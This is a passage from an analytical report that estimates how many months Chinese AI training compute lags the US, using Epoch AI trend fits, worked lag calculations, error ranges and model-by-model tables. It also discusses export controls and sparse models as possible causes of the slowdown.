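3. If the types are that close, fit each one to nine-tenths of the data, predict the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has had its turn. Choose the type with the smallest mean squared error.
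4. If those errors differ by less than 5%, choose the type with the fewest parameters.

Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to China's training compute, which meet in October 2021 and show growth of 2.9-fold a year after that. It fitted a single line to the rest of the world's, which grew 4.8-fold a year. Epoch AI then extended the Chinese line and found that it would take about two years to reach the other line's January 2025 level.

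Epoch AI estimated its error ranges with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on a new sample drawn at random from the models, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It did this 1,000 times, repeating the search for breakpoints each time, and took its 90% ranges from the spread of the results.

### How sensitive the two years are

In one of several alternatives to its main analysis, Epoch AI counted only record models and found that Chinese compute had grown 3.1-fold a year since late 2021 and non-Chinese compute 4.2-fold. On those trends, the ratio of non-Chinese to Chinese compute grows by 35% a year, compared with 66% in the main analysis.

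Choosing strictly by the lowest BIC changes the lag more. The Chinese trend then jumps in April 2021 and grows 3.5-fold a year afterwards, while the non-Chinese trend has a breakpoint in December 2019 and grows 4.3-fold a year after that. At 3.5-fold annual growth, the catch-up time falls from two years to about one and a half.

Epoch AI's rules allowed it to pass over these fits only if their BIC values were within 2 points of those of the chosen fits. The data therefore barely favour either version. Because the choice changes the catch-up time by half a year, the two-year estimate should be quoted together with the estimate of one and a half years.

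Epoch AI requires at least ten models per line segment, a minimum it calls somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to five gives the non-Chinese trend a breakpoint in late 2019 and growth of 4.4-fold instead of 4.8-fold. This has little direct effect on the catch-up time, which depends on Chinese growth, but it changes the lag estimated by looking back along the non-Chinese trend.

### One dataset, 16 months and 24 months

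Epoch AI's two-year figure implies a ratio between the trends. If Chinese compute needs two years at 2.9-fold growth, the non-Chinese trend must have been

2.9^2 = 8.4

times as high in January 2025. Since "about two years" is a rounded figure, the ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 10.

The same ratio can also tell us how long ago the non-Chinese trend was at the level that China had reached by January 2025. That depends on non-Chinese growth:

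ln(8.4) / ln(4.8) = 1.36 years, or 16 months.

The same trend lines can therefore give matched-level lags of 16 and 24 months, both correct, because the lag depends on the compute level at which it is measured. The leaders' trend line passed China's January 2025 level 16 months before that date, while China's trend line reaches the leaders' January 2025 level 24 months after it. The second lag is longer because China's compute is growing more slowly, so the time between the two lines increases at higher levels of compute.

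China could catch up in this sense and still be behind. If both trends continued, Chinese compute would reach the target in January 2027, but the non-Chinese trend would by then be 23 times as high as China's. The backward-looking lag would have grown from 16 months to 24, and China would need another 35 months to reach the January 2027 level of the non-Chinese trend.

The backward-looking figure is also less sensitive to the choice of fit.

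| Fit | Growth in China | Growth elsewhere | Ratio in January 2025 | Looking forwards | Looking backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's main result | 2.9-fold | 4.8-fold | 8.4 | 24 months | 16 months |
| Lowest BIC | 3.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 6.5 | 18 months | 15 months |
| Record models only | 3.1-fold | 4.2-fold | 8.4 (assumed) | 23 months | 18 months |

Only the growth rates and the first two forward-looking figures are Epoch AI's. The other figures follow from the formulas. The last row uses the ratio from the main result because Epoch AI gave only growth rates for the record models. In the second row, the steeper Chinese trend shortens the catch-up time in two ways. It closes a given gap faster, which alone would reduce 24 months to 20, and it ends at a higher level, which leaves a smaller gap to close.

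Anyone publishing a lag should therefore say whether they measured it backwards along the US trend or forwards along the Chinese one. If they don't, readers can usually tell from the growth factor they used, which is near 5 for the US trend and near 3 for the Chinese one.

### Kimi K3 by matched level

K3 came out on 16 July 2026. Its training compute, with a central estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is almost exactly equal to that of GPT-4, released in March 2023, so K3 is 40 months behind.

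Models rarely match as closely as these two, so scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag when they don't. We can compare the Chinese model with the next US model above it, which understates the lag, or with the next one below it, which overstates it. We can also fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the lag between the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing, but the result depends on the choice of regression, and the lines can hide a sudden change.

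For K3's capabilities, the models above and below it gave a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend lines gave 6.1. The range for compute is far wider because US records are further apart. GPT-4, which came out 40 months before K3, used slightly less compute. The next clearly larger US model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, came out in December 2023, 31 months before K3. Interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale puts K3 very close to GPT-4, so 40 months is a better estimate than 31. But this depends on the assumed token count. If K3 was trained on 50 trillion tokens, it would be almost halfway between the two, and its lag would be 36 months.

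The 40-month lag for K3 may not be the lag for China as a whole. If Epoch AI's estimate for Doubao-pro is right, that model reached GPT-4's level of training compute in 2024, and China's lag at that level is at most 21 months. K3 is the first Chinese model at that level only if the estimates for Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus are both too high. There are reasons to doubt both estimates, but an analyst who uses 40 months as the national lag is relying on those doubts and should explain them.

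### Kimi K3 by conversion

The converted lag between K3 and Grok 4, the largest US run with a published estimate, is

ln(5.0 × 10^26 / 2.2 × 10^25) / ln(4.8) = 2.0 years, or 24 months.

Most of the difference between these 24 months and the 40 months comes from the age of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. By this calculation, US compute would have been at K3's level 24 months earlier, in July 2023. K3 came out 12 months after Grok 4, so the total lag is 36 months.

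Adding those months requires no assumption about US models released after Grok 4, because the backward-looking lag depends only on when US compute passed K3's level. Multiplying Grok 4's compute by 4.8 to estimate the US level in July 2026, then converting the larger ratio of 110, gives the same 36 months, because the extra year of growth converts back into exactly one year. Adding the months to that result as well would count the year twice.

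The remaining four months come from uneven growth. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, US record compute rose 24-fold in 28 months, or 3.9-fold a year. At the assumed rate of 4.8-fold a year, the same increase would have taken 24 months.

Most of that slowdown came at the end. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists Grok-3 at 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP, with a release date of 17 February 2025. Grok 4 came out almost five months later with only 8% more compute, though steady growth would have nearly doubled Grok-3's compute in that time. Starting from Grok-3 instead gives a converted lag of 23 months. Adding the 17 months between its release and K3's gives 40 months, the same total as in the comparison with GPT-4.

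| Calculation for Kimi K3 | Months |
|---|---|
| Time since GPT-4, at about the same compute | 40 |
| Ratio to Grok 4, converted at 4.8-fold growth | 24 |
| The same, plus the time since Grok 4's release | 36 |
| Ratio to Grok-3, converted, plus the time since its release | 40 |

The exact agreement in the last row is partly luck. With Epoch AI's later, lower estimate for Grok-3 (3.5 × 10^26 FLOP), the total is 38 months. Grok 4's figure is also uncertain, because it depends largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI says are often vague. If the true figure were twice as high, the converted lag would be five months longer, which is more than the difference we are trying to explain.

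Converting a compute ratio into months works only if the reference model was at or near the compute record when it came out. GPT-5 was far below the record. If we convert the ratio between K3 and GPT-5 into months as if GPT-5 were on the US growth trend, then add the time since its release, we get 20 months, half the time since GPT-4. When the reference model is in doubt, the matched-level comparison is a useful check because its dates don't depend on the growth rate.

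### When Chinese compute would reach Grok 4's level

The same 23-fold gap takes much longer to close when counted forwards from K3. If Chinese record compute grows 2.9-fold a year, it would reach Grok 4's level in 35 months, around June 2029. At the 3.5-fold annual growth of Epoch AI's alternative fit, it would take 30 months.

Neither rate includes data from after January 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and K3 allow a rough check, since both compute estimates come from counting parameters and tokens. Compute rose 6.6-fold in the 19 months between them, or about 3.3-fold a year, which is between the two rates. But the result depends on the starting model, and the Chinese compute record has not grown at all since Doubao-pro.

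The length of the gap also depends on the starting date. The analyst scaling01 calculated a forward-looking capability gap of 11 months, counting from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Counted from K3's release, the gap was eight months. Epoch AI counts catch-up time from the date of the analysis. For Grok 4, the projected catch-up date in 2029 is 47 months after Grok 4's release and 35 months after K3's.

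Grok 4 is also an old model to compare against. If US record compute had kept growing 4.8-fold a year after July 2025, it would have been about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP when K3 came out, and China would take 53 months from K3 to reach that level at 2.9-fold growth a year. The rough estimates of GPT-6 Astra's training compute are lower than that and would make the catch-up time 35 to 45 months.

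## Putting an error range on the months

The converted lag of 24 months between Kimi K3 and Grok 4 depends on two uncertain compute estimates, and Epoch AI gives its figure for Grok 4 the lowest of its three confidence grades. If that grade is taken literally, the lag could be off by more than two years in either direction. Better evidence narrows the range considerably, but some errors remain no matter how many models an analyst adds.

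### What the confidence grades mean

Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined each grade as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Grade | Factor either way | Orders of magnitude | Months at 4.8-fold growth | Months at 2.9-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | about 3 | 0.5 | 9 | 13 |
| Likely | 10 | 1 | 18 | 26 |
| Speculative | about 31 | 1.5 | 26 | 39 |

The 4.8-fold column is for lags measured backwards along the US trend, and the 2.9-fold column is for catch-up times.

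The grade depends on how much the estimator had to assume. Epoch AI calls an estimate Confident if the developer reported the figure, or reported everything needed to calculate it. Guessing the utilisation doesn't lower the grade, because the usual range of 30–50% spans less than a factor of two. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one Nvidia V100 chip, but its developers didn't report the arithmetic precision. The precision could change the compute estimate fourfold, which is enough to lower the grade to Likely. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually Speculative.

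Each record has one grade, which describes the most uncertain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are blank. Compute is usually the most uncertain, so the grade often describes it. But Epoch AI has filled in the confidence field for 3,535 models and the compute field for only 1,429, so for at least 2,100 models the confidence field doesn't describe compute.

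The grades are also coarse. GPT-4 is graded Speculative, which would put its compute anywhere from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 26 months each way. The notes on GPT-4 in *Compute-intensive models* give a narrower 90% range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about seven months down and six months up. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also Speculative, but the 90% error range that Epoch AI found for benchmark imputation extends only to a factor of five, or 12 months. Readers should therefore use the grade only when the notes give no specific range. GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4 Turbo have neither a range nor a grade, since their confidence status is "Unknown".

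### Combining the errors of two models

A compute ratio contains the errors of both estimates. If those errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel, so the combined range is narrower than their sum:

Combined error = √(Chinese error² + US error²),

with all errors in orders of magnitude. For a Confident Chinese estimate and a Speculative US one, the result is √(0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.6 orders of magnitude, or 28 months. Simply adding the two errors would give 35 months, but the lag is that far off only if both estimates are at the limits of their ranges and in opposite directions.

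| Months either way, at 4.8-fold growth | US: Confident | US: Likely | US: Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Confident | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| Chinese: Likely | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Chinese: Speculative | 28 | 32 | 37 |

The width of the error range depends mostly on the less certain of the two estimates. When the US estimate is Speculative, improving the Chinese one from Likely to Confident narrows the range only from 32 months to 28.

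This is the problem with comparing K3 and Grok 4. K3's token range of 20 to 50 trillion amounts to an error of about 0.2 orders of magnitude, much smaller than Grok 4's 1.5. The combined error is 27 months, so the converted lag of 24 months could be anywhere from −3 to 51 months. A negative lag would mean that K3 was trained with more compute than Grok 4.

Grok-3 is a better reference because its estimate is rated Confident in *Compute-intensive models*. Combining its error with K3's gives an error of about nine and a half months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates 4.8-fold yearly growth for frontier models worldwide, with a 90% range of 4.1 to 5.6. That range changes the lag by two to three months, which brings the total error to about ten months. Including the 17 months between the two releases, the lag is 40 months, with a range of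 30 to 50.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

A trend line depends on many models, so random errors in their estimates partly cancel. If a single estimate has an error of 1 order of magnitude, the average of 49 such estimates, the number of Chinese models in Epoch AI's regression, has an error of 1/√49 = 0.14 orders of magnitude. Analysts measure the lag at the end of the trend line, where the line is less certain than in the middle. If the models' release dates are evenly spread, the error there is about twice as large, at 0.29 orders of magnitude. This is equivalent to five months, compared with 18 months for a single Likely model.

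Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the models share. If an analyst estimates every Chinese model's training compute from chip-hours and assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure is 25%, all the estimates are 60% too high. The estimated lag is then 3.6 months too short, whether there are five models or 500. Errors affect the lag only if they differ between the countries, since equal ones cancel in the ratio.

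Some compute estimates depend on others, so an error in the estimate for GPT-4 could carry over to those for several other US models. Epoch AI calculated Grok-3's compute partly from xAI's statements that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much as Grok-2. The estimate for Inflection-2.5, another US model, also started from its developer's comparison with GPT-4.

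Missing a whole class of models has a similar effect. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have no compute figure. All eight come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they include OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. If such models took more compute than those with figures, the estimated US trend is too low and the estimated lag too short. Adding more Chinese models, or more small US ones, would not correct this.

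Selecting the largest models introduces another error. A model is more likely to enter the top ten, or to look like a record, if someone has overestimated its compute. The top of a ranking therefore tends to contain more overestimates than underestimates, especially if the estimates are poor. The compute estimates for the two largest Chinese models of 2024, GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro, may be too high for this reason.

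### What a bootstrap range covers

Epoch AI's bootstrap range for each trend shows how much the result depends on which models are in the sample and how far they scatter around the trend line. It also covers independent errors in the compute estimates, because these add to the scatter. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* also added random noise to each estimate, because it treated the figures as accurate only to within about a factor of two. This is cautious, but it counts some of the same error twice.

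Resampling cannot account for an error shared by all the models or for models missing from the database. The range also depends on the analyst's choices. In its 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI left out DeepMind's two Go programs and found that compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90% range of 3.6 to 4.9. Including them lowered the best fit to 3.3-fold, which is outside that range. The two rates give lags of 26 and 31 months for the 23-fold ratio between Grok 4 and K3.

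Bootstrap ranges become very wide when the data cover only a short period. The same study found growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6. For models released after February 2022, it found growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 11.8. A tenfold gap would equal 68 months at the low end of that second range and 11 months at the high end. Analysts testing whether export controls have changed China's growth rate have to work with similarly short periods.

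### Why matched-level lags jump

When someone revises a compute estimate, a converted lag changes smoothly. A matched-level lag stays the same unless the revision changes which US model is the match, in which case the lag can change by many months.

Doubao-pro shows how this happens. *Compute-intensive models* lists it at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a date of 28 October 2024. That is between GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10^25), which came out nine months apart. The first US model with at least Doubao-pro's compute is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the lag is 11 months. If Doubao-pro's true compute was 17% lower, the match is GPT-4 and the lag is 19 months. The same revision would change a converted lag by less than a month and a half. (GPT-4 Turbo is also between the two, at 2.2 × 10^25, but it came out only a month before Gemini 1.0 Ultra.)

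Revising the compute estimate for the US model can have the same effect. The 90% range for GPT-4's training compute extends to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance that training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Interpolating between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a logarithmic scale avoids the jump and gives a lag of about 18 months.

The estimate for Doubao-pro could change much more. Epoch AI's notes trace its 500 billion parameters to a post on a Chinese investor site. According to the post, the model was not a mixture-of-experts model, so all its parameters would be active. But the post also described the 500-billion-parameter model as still in training, and said ByteDance had started at 35 billion. If the released model had 35 billion parameters and the same training data, its compute was 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3's. Epoch AI also calculated the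 token count indirectly, from a claim that ByteDance used about 10% of 500 terabytes of data. Epoch AI grades the record Speculative, although its mid-2025 list labels the same estimate "High-precision".

The ten-month lag at 10^25 FLOP is just as fragile, because it depends on GLM-4, estimated at 1.2 × 10^25. Zhipu AI reported the ten trillion training tokens, but the figure of 200 billion parameters is another website's speculative, unsourced estimate. Epoch AI grades the record "Likely". If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that grade implies only a 55% chance that GLM-4 passed the threshold. Without GLM-4, the first Chinese model above 10^25 FLOP is GLM-4-Plus, and the lag is 17 months. If GLM-4-Plus, whose compute is imputed, also fell short, the next candidate is Doubao-pro, and the lag is 19 months.

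Jumps can also keep a range narrow. If the US estimates are roughly right, the US match for K3's compute of 1.2 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP can only be GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which gives a lag of 40, 32 or 31 months, respectively.

### Larger runs that nobody has disclosed

Companies also train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu note in their account of research spending. If a hidden US run was larger than Grok 4, the true compute ratio is higher than estimated, and the 24 months between K3 and Grok 4 is a minimum. Such a run probably exists, because Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, a year after its release, and the closed US models of 2026 have no published estimates.

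A hidden Chinese run would have the opposite effect, making the same figure a maximum. The hardware for a run larger than K3's exists. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a database entry of November 2026, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. With the utilisation (30%) and uptime (75%) assumed earlier for DeepSeek's Huawei chips, a 90-day run on the whole site could perform

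81,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 989 trillion × 0.30 × 0.75 = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is more than six times K3's estimate, and it would reduce the converted lag behind Grok 4 from 24 months to 10. It is a ceiling, and doesn't show that anyone has trained a model with that much compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so the same calculation gives Colossus 2 a ceiling of 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP. If developers had used both sites in this way, the ratio of 14 between the ceilings would convert to a lag of 20 months.

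Smuggling makes China's ceiling harder to establish than America's. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The difference between the two is 16 times Horinger's capacity.

K3's 40-month lag behind GPT-4 is a maximum for China as a whole, because an undisclosed Chinese model could have reached GPT-4's level earlier. The lag of "at least 17 months" at 10^26 FLOP assumes that no Chinese developer had secretly passed that level by the time K3 came out.

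### How to report a lag

1. State the definition (matched-level, converted or catch-up) and any growth rate used.
2. Name the models, with their compute estimates and release dates, and give the date of the database copy.
3. Give a range in months that combines the errors on both sides. For a matched-level lag, list the other US models that could be the match.
4. Name the assumption that matters most and give the result if it is wrong. Add "at least" or "at most" if undisclosed runs could change the figure in only one direction.

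A report could state China's matched-level lag at Kimi K3's compute this way: "Kimi K3 (July 2026, about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP) came out 40 months after GPT-4 (March 2023, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP), so China's lag at that level is at most 40 months. The range of 31 to 40 months assumes that Epoch AI overestimated the compute of Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus. If the Doubao-pro estimate alone is right, China reached GPT-4's level after 19 months."

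## How the lag figures changed from 2022 to 2026

Kimi K3 came out 40 months after GPT-4, the US model closest to it in training compute. The same comparison gives a lag of either 4 or 16 months for the largest Chinese model at the end of 2022, depending on which compute estimates the analyst accepts. The lag has grown under both sets of estimates, but the very short lags before 2025 all come from poorly documented models.

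### The series from the database as it stands

For each date, the table below lists the Chinese language model with the highest compute estimate up to then and the first US model with at least as much. The rows up to 2024 come from *Compute-intensive models*, whose newest entries date from March 2025. GLM-4-Plus remains the Chinese model with the highest estimate, because the estimates for the later Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25 FLOP) and Kimi K3 (2.2 × 10^25 FLOP) are lower.

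| Date | Chinese record model | Compute and grade | First US model at that level | Lag at release | Lag at the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan (December 2021) | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, Confident | FLAN 137B (September 2021) | 4 months | 16 months |
| End of 2023 | SenseChat (April 2023) | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Speculative | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 month | 10 months |
| End of 2024 | GLM-4-Plus (August 2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Unknown | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 9 months | 13 months |
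| End of 2025 | GLM-4-Plus | as above | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9 months | 25 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-4-Plus | as above | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9 months | 31 months |

The lag at release is the matched-level lag, which stays at nine months for as long as GLM-4-Plus remains the largest Chinese model. The lag at the date is the time from the US model's release to the date in the row, so it grows until a Chinese model reaches a higher US level.

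None of the three Chinese records has both a published parameter count and a published token count. Baidu published the size of ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but Epoch AI had to estimate the token count from the size of the text files. SenseTime published SenseChat's parameter count, 180 billion, and the size of its computing cluster. Epoch AI assumed that all 27,000 chips in the cluster trained the model for 30 days at 30% utilisation, which gives 3.89 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the same figure to three digits, but this is a coincidence, since neither assumption comes from information about the actual run. For GLM-4-Plus, Epoch AI had only test scores.

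### The series from well-documented models

The next table includes a Chinese model only if its developer published its total training compute, or enough about the model and its data to estimate it within about a factor of three. Kimi K3 qualifies because its active parameter count is public and the plausible range for its training tokens is fairly narrow. GLM-4, Doubao-pro and Qwen3-Max do not qualify.

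| Date | Chinese record model | Compute | US match | Lag at release | Lag at the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Yuan 1.0, Inspur (October 2021) | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 16 months | 31 months |
| End of 2023 | Qwen-72B, Alibaba (November 2023) | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | PaLM (April 2022) | 20 months | 21 months |
| End of 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba (September 2024) | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18 months | 22 months |
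| End of 2025 | Pangu Ultra, Huawei (April 2025) | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | 25 months | 34 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI (July 2026) | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | 40 months | 40 months |

GPT-3 counts as a match for Yuan 1.0 although it used 11% less compute, and GPT-4 counts as a match for Kimi K3 although it used 4% less. Both differences are well within the errors of the estimates.

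The 2022 row changes the most, because the database figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is probably about three times too high. Epoch AI calculated that figure from the model's 260 billion parameters (*ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, 2021) and 668 billion tokens, its estimate for the four terabytes of text in Baidu's collection. But Baidu may not have trained on the whole collection. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, cite the developers' estimate of 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips, or 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days. That is 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the same as GPT-3's total. To reach the database figure in 28 days, each chip would have had to sustain 210 TFLOP/s, well above the V100's peak of 125 TFLOP/s.

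Yuan 1.0 came out two months before ERNIE 3.0 Titan and took slightly more compute. Its developers reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days and compared that with 3,650 for GPT-3.

GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released in August 2022, is another candidate for that row. Ding and Xiao estimate its training compute at 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, based on two months on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. However, the database notes on xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua, describe a cluster of 96 servers with eight A100s each. If GLM-130B used the same cluster, its compute was eight times higher, about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly level with Yuan 1.0, released ten months earlier.

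US estimates can have the same fault. Epoch AI's figure for Google's FLAN 137B assumes that Google used all 2.49 trillion tokens in the dataset, so the model is not a match in the second table. If the figure is right, the lag for Qwen-72B is 27 months instead of 20. The database lists Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, at 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP, but an estimate from its parameters and tokens is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Both values are below Qwen-72B's compute, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the table.

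The lag at release dips from 20 to 18 months in 2024 because the US match changes from PaLM to GPT-4. Interpolating between US models on a logarithmic scale removes the dip and gives 15, 23, 23, 28 and 40 months for the five rows. (This leaves out GPT-3.5, whose speculative estimate is only 2% above PaLM's.)

### GPT-4's long shadow

GPT-4 used about eight times as much training compute as PaLM, which came out 11 months earlier. Every Chinese model between those two levels therefore has GPT-4 as its US match, and its lag is measured from GPT-4's release date. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B entered this range in June 2024, with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and a lag of 15 months. Kimi K3 reached the top of the range in July 2026. Among well-documented models, China took 25 months to cross a range that OpenAI crossed with a single release, and the lag grew by 25 months over that period.

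This helps explain how GLM-4 could be ten months behind GPT-4 in January 2024 while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 37 months behind it in April 2026. Both models are matched to GPT-4, although they used less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also never the Chinese record model, so its lag describes only one developer's flagship.

Even so, it would be odd for a leading developer in 2026 to use less compute than Zhipu AI had used more than two years earlier. The estimate for GLM-4 is probably too high. The 200 billion parameters are a third-party guess, and the ten trillion tokens come from a June 2024 paper that describes the training of the GLM-4 models "to date", so the January version may have been trained on fewer. With ten trillion tokens and the 130 billion parameters of the previous generation, GLM-4 would have taken 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, from August 2025,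 took only 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The long gaps between US records could also make the lag fall suddenly. After Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the next US model with a higher estimate was Grok-3, 14 months later. A Chinese model released in January 2027 would be 37 months behind if it used slightly less compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but 23 months behind if it used slightly more, because it would then be matched to Grok-3. A newspaper could report the second result as a sudden Chinese catch-up, though the difference in compute might be a few percent.

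### Fast growth until late 2021, slower growth afterwards

Epoch AI's January 2025 regression dated the bend in the Chinese trend to October 2021, the month Inspur released Yuan 1.0. Training compute had grown very fast until then. In Ding and Xiao's data, China's first large pre-trained language model, CPM, took 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP in December 2020. Huawei's PanGu-α took about 6.9 × 10^22 in April 2021, and Yuan 1.0 took 3.5 × 10^23 in October, 540 times as much as CPM ten months earlier.

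Growth like that is possible only from a very low starting point. When CPM came out, OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 with nearly 500 times as much compute and shown that the method worked. Chinese developers could get most of the way to GPT-3's level by using existing chips to train a known design. Going further required larger clusters, as it did for developers everywhere.

The compute of well-documented Chinese records rose 62-fold in the 57 months from Yuan 1.0 to Kimi K3, or 2.4-fold a year. The United States made a similar increase, 67-fold, in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. China took 23 months longer, which is almost exactly how much the lag grew, from 16 to 40 months.

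Chinese growth after 2021 was also uneven.

| Period | Models | Increase | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to November 2023 | Yuan 1.0 to Qwen-72B | 3.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Qwen-72B to Qwen2.5-72B | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| September 2024 to July 2026 | Qwen2.5-72B to Kimi K3 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

In the middle period, Alibaba kept its largest open model at about 72 billion parameters and increased the training data from 3 trillion tokens to 18 trillion.

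Overestimating the early models' compute makes the later slowdown look worse than it was. Measured from ERNIE 3.0 Titan to Kimi K3, Chinese training compute grew 2.0-fold a year if the database figure for Titan is used, and 2.5-fold if the developers' figure is used. Even the higher rate is far below the 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so correcting the early estimates doesn't remove the slowdown.

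### Did chip limits cause the slowdown?

The US government first restricted exports of Nvidia's leading AI chips to China in October 2022, a year after the bend, so export controls cannot have caused it.

A shortage of compute could still have contributed, because some Chinese developers were short of it before the controls. Ding and Xiao report that Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model on 128 A100s for 120 days but cut the run to 35 days. Even the full run would have used only about 40% of GPT-3's training compute. Budget or access within China limited these developers, at a time when companies could still buy A100s freely.

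Export controls are a better explanation for the period after 2024. Nvidia sold the H800 in China until the US government extended the controls to it in October 2023. A developer that bought H800s before then could still use them in 2024, when the documented record rose sixfold, but would have had more trouble expanding its cluster afterwards. The timing fits, but five record models are too few to separate the effect of the controls from the decisions of individual companies. Alibaba's sixfold increase, for example, could have come from giving a larger share of its existing chips to one model.

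What ByteDance had built by early 2024 suggests that the controls did not set a hard ceiling. *Compute-intensive models* includes a run that ByteDance described in a February 2024 paper on its MegaScale training system. It used 12,288 A100s, about half the number that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4, and sustained 2,166 petaFLOP/s in total. In 90 days, such a cluster could perform

2,166 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

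That is more than the largest well-documented Chinese model before Kimi K3 used. So at least one Chinese company had the hardware for a much larger training run two years before such a model appears in the second table.

### Did sparse models reduce the compute?

Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models let a developer add parameters without a proportional increase in compute. DeepSeek's first large model, from January 2024, used all 67 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Training compute still rose 12-fold, entirely because DeepSeek increased the training data from 2 trillion tokens to 33 trillion.

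But a developer training a sparse model can still use all its chips. DeepSeek could have used any spare capacity to train on more tokens or with more active parameters. Sparse models reduce training compute only if developers decide the performance is good enough and stop earlier, and there is no direct evidence of how often that happens.

Chinese developers were also building sparse models before growth slowed. Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, had ten trillion parameters but was trained with 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute. Developers outside China use the design too. xAI's Grok-1 activates a quarter of its parameters for each token, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model. The Chinese models of 2026 are considerably sparser than Grok-1, so sparsity may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

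Part of the apparent effect may come from the rule of counting six operations per active parameter and token. For Hunyuan-Large, a sparse model with 52 billion active parameters, Tencent counts about 9.6, which raises the estimate from 2.2 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 2.9-fold growth a year, the difference equals five months of growth. Tencent's factor seems unusually high, since the rule was only about 11% too low for DeepSeek-V3, but it shows that estimates for sparse models can be too low as well as too high.

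Sparse designs can also produce misleading new data points. Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0 as a family of models that share parameters but differ in depth, number of experts and number of active experts. It then extracted ERNIE 5.1 from that family, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*. The headline figure excludes the large amount of compute Baidu had already used to train ERNIE 5.0. An analyst who entered ERNIE 5.1 as a separate run would wrongly record a sharp drop in Baidu's training compute.

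### Could ByteDance have closed the gap earlier?

Counting an undisclosed or badly documented training run could remove much of the growth in the lag. ByteDance is the most likely to have done one, since it had the MegaScale cluster and publishes little about its leading models. At the reported speed, that cluster would have needed 112 days to reach GPT-4's compute and 134 days to reach the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Doubao-pro. If ByteDance had started a 112-day run when it published the MegaScale paper, it would have matched GPT-4's compute in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release.

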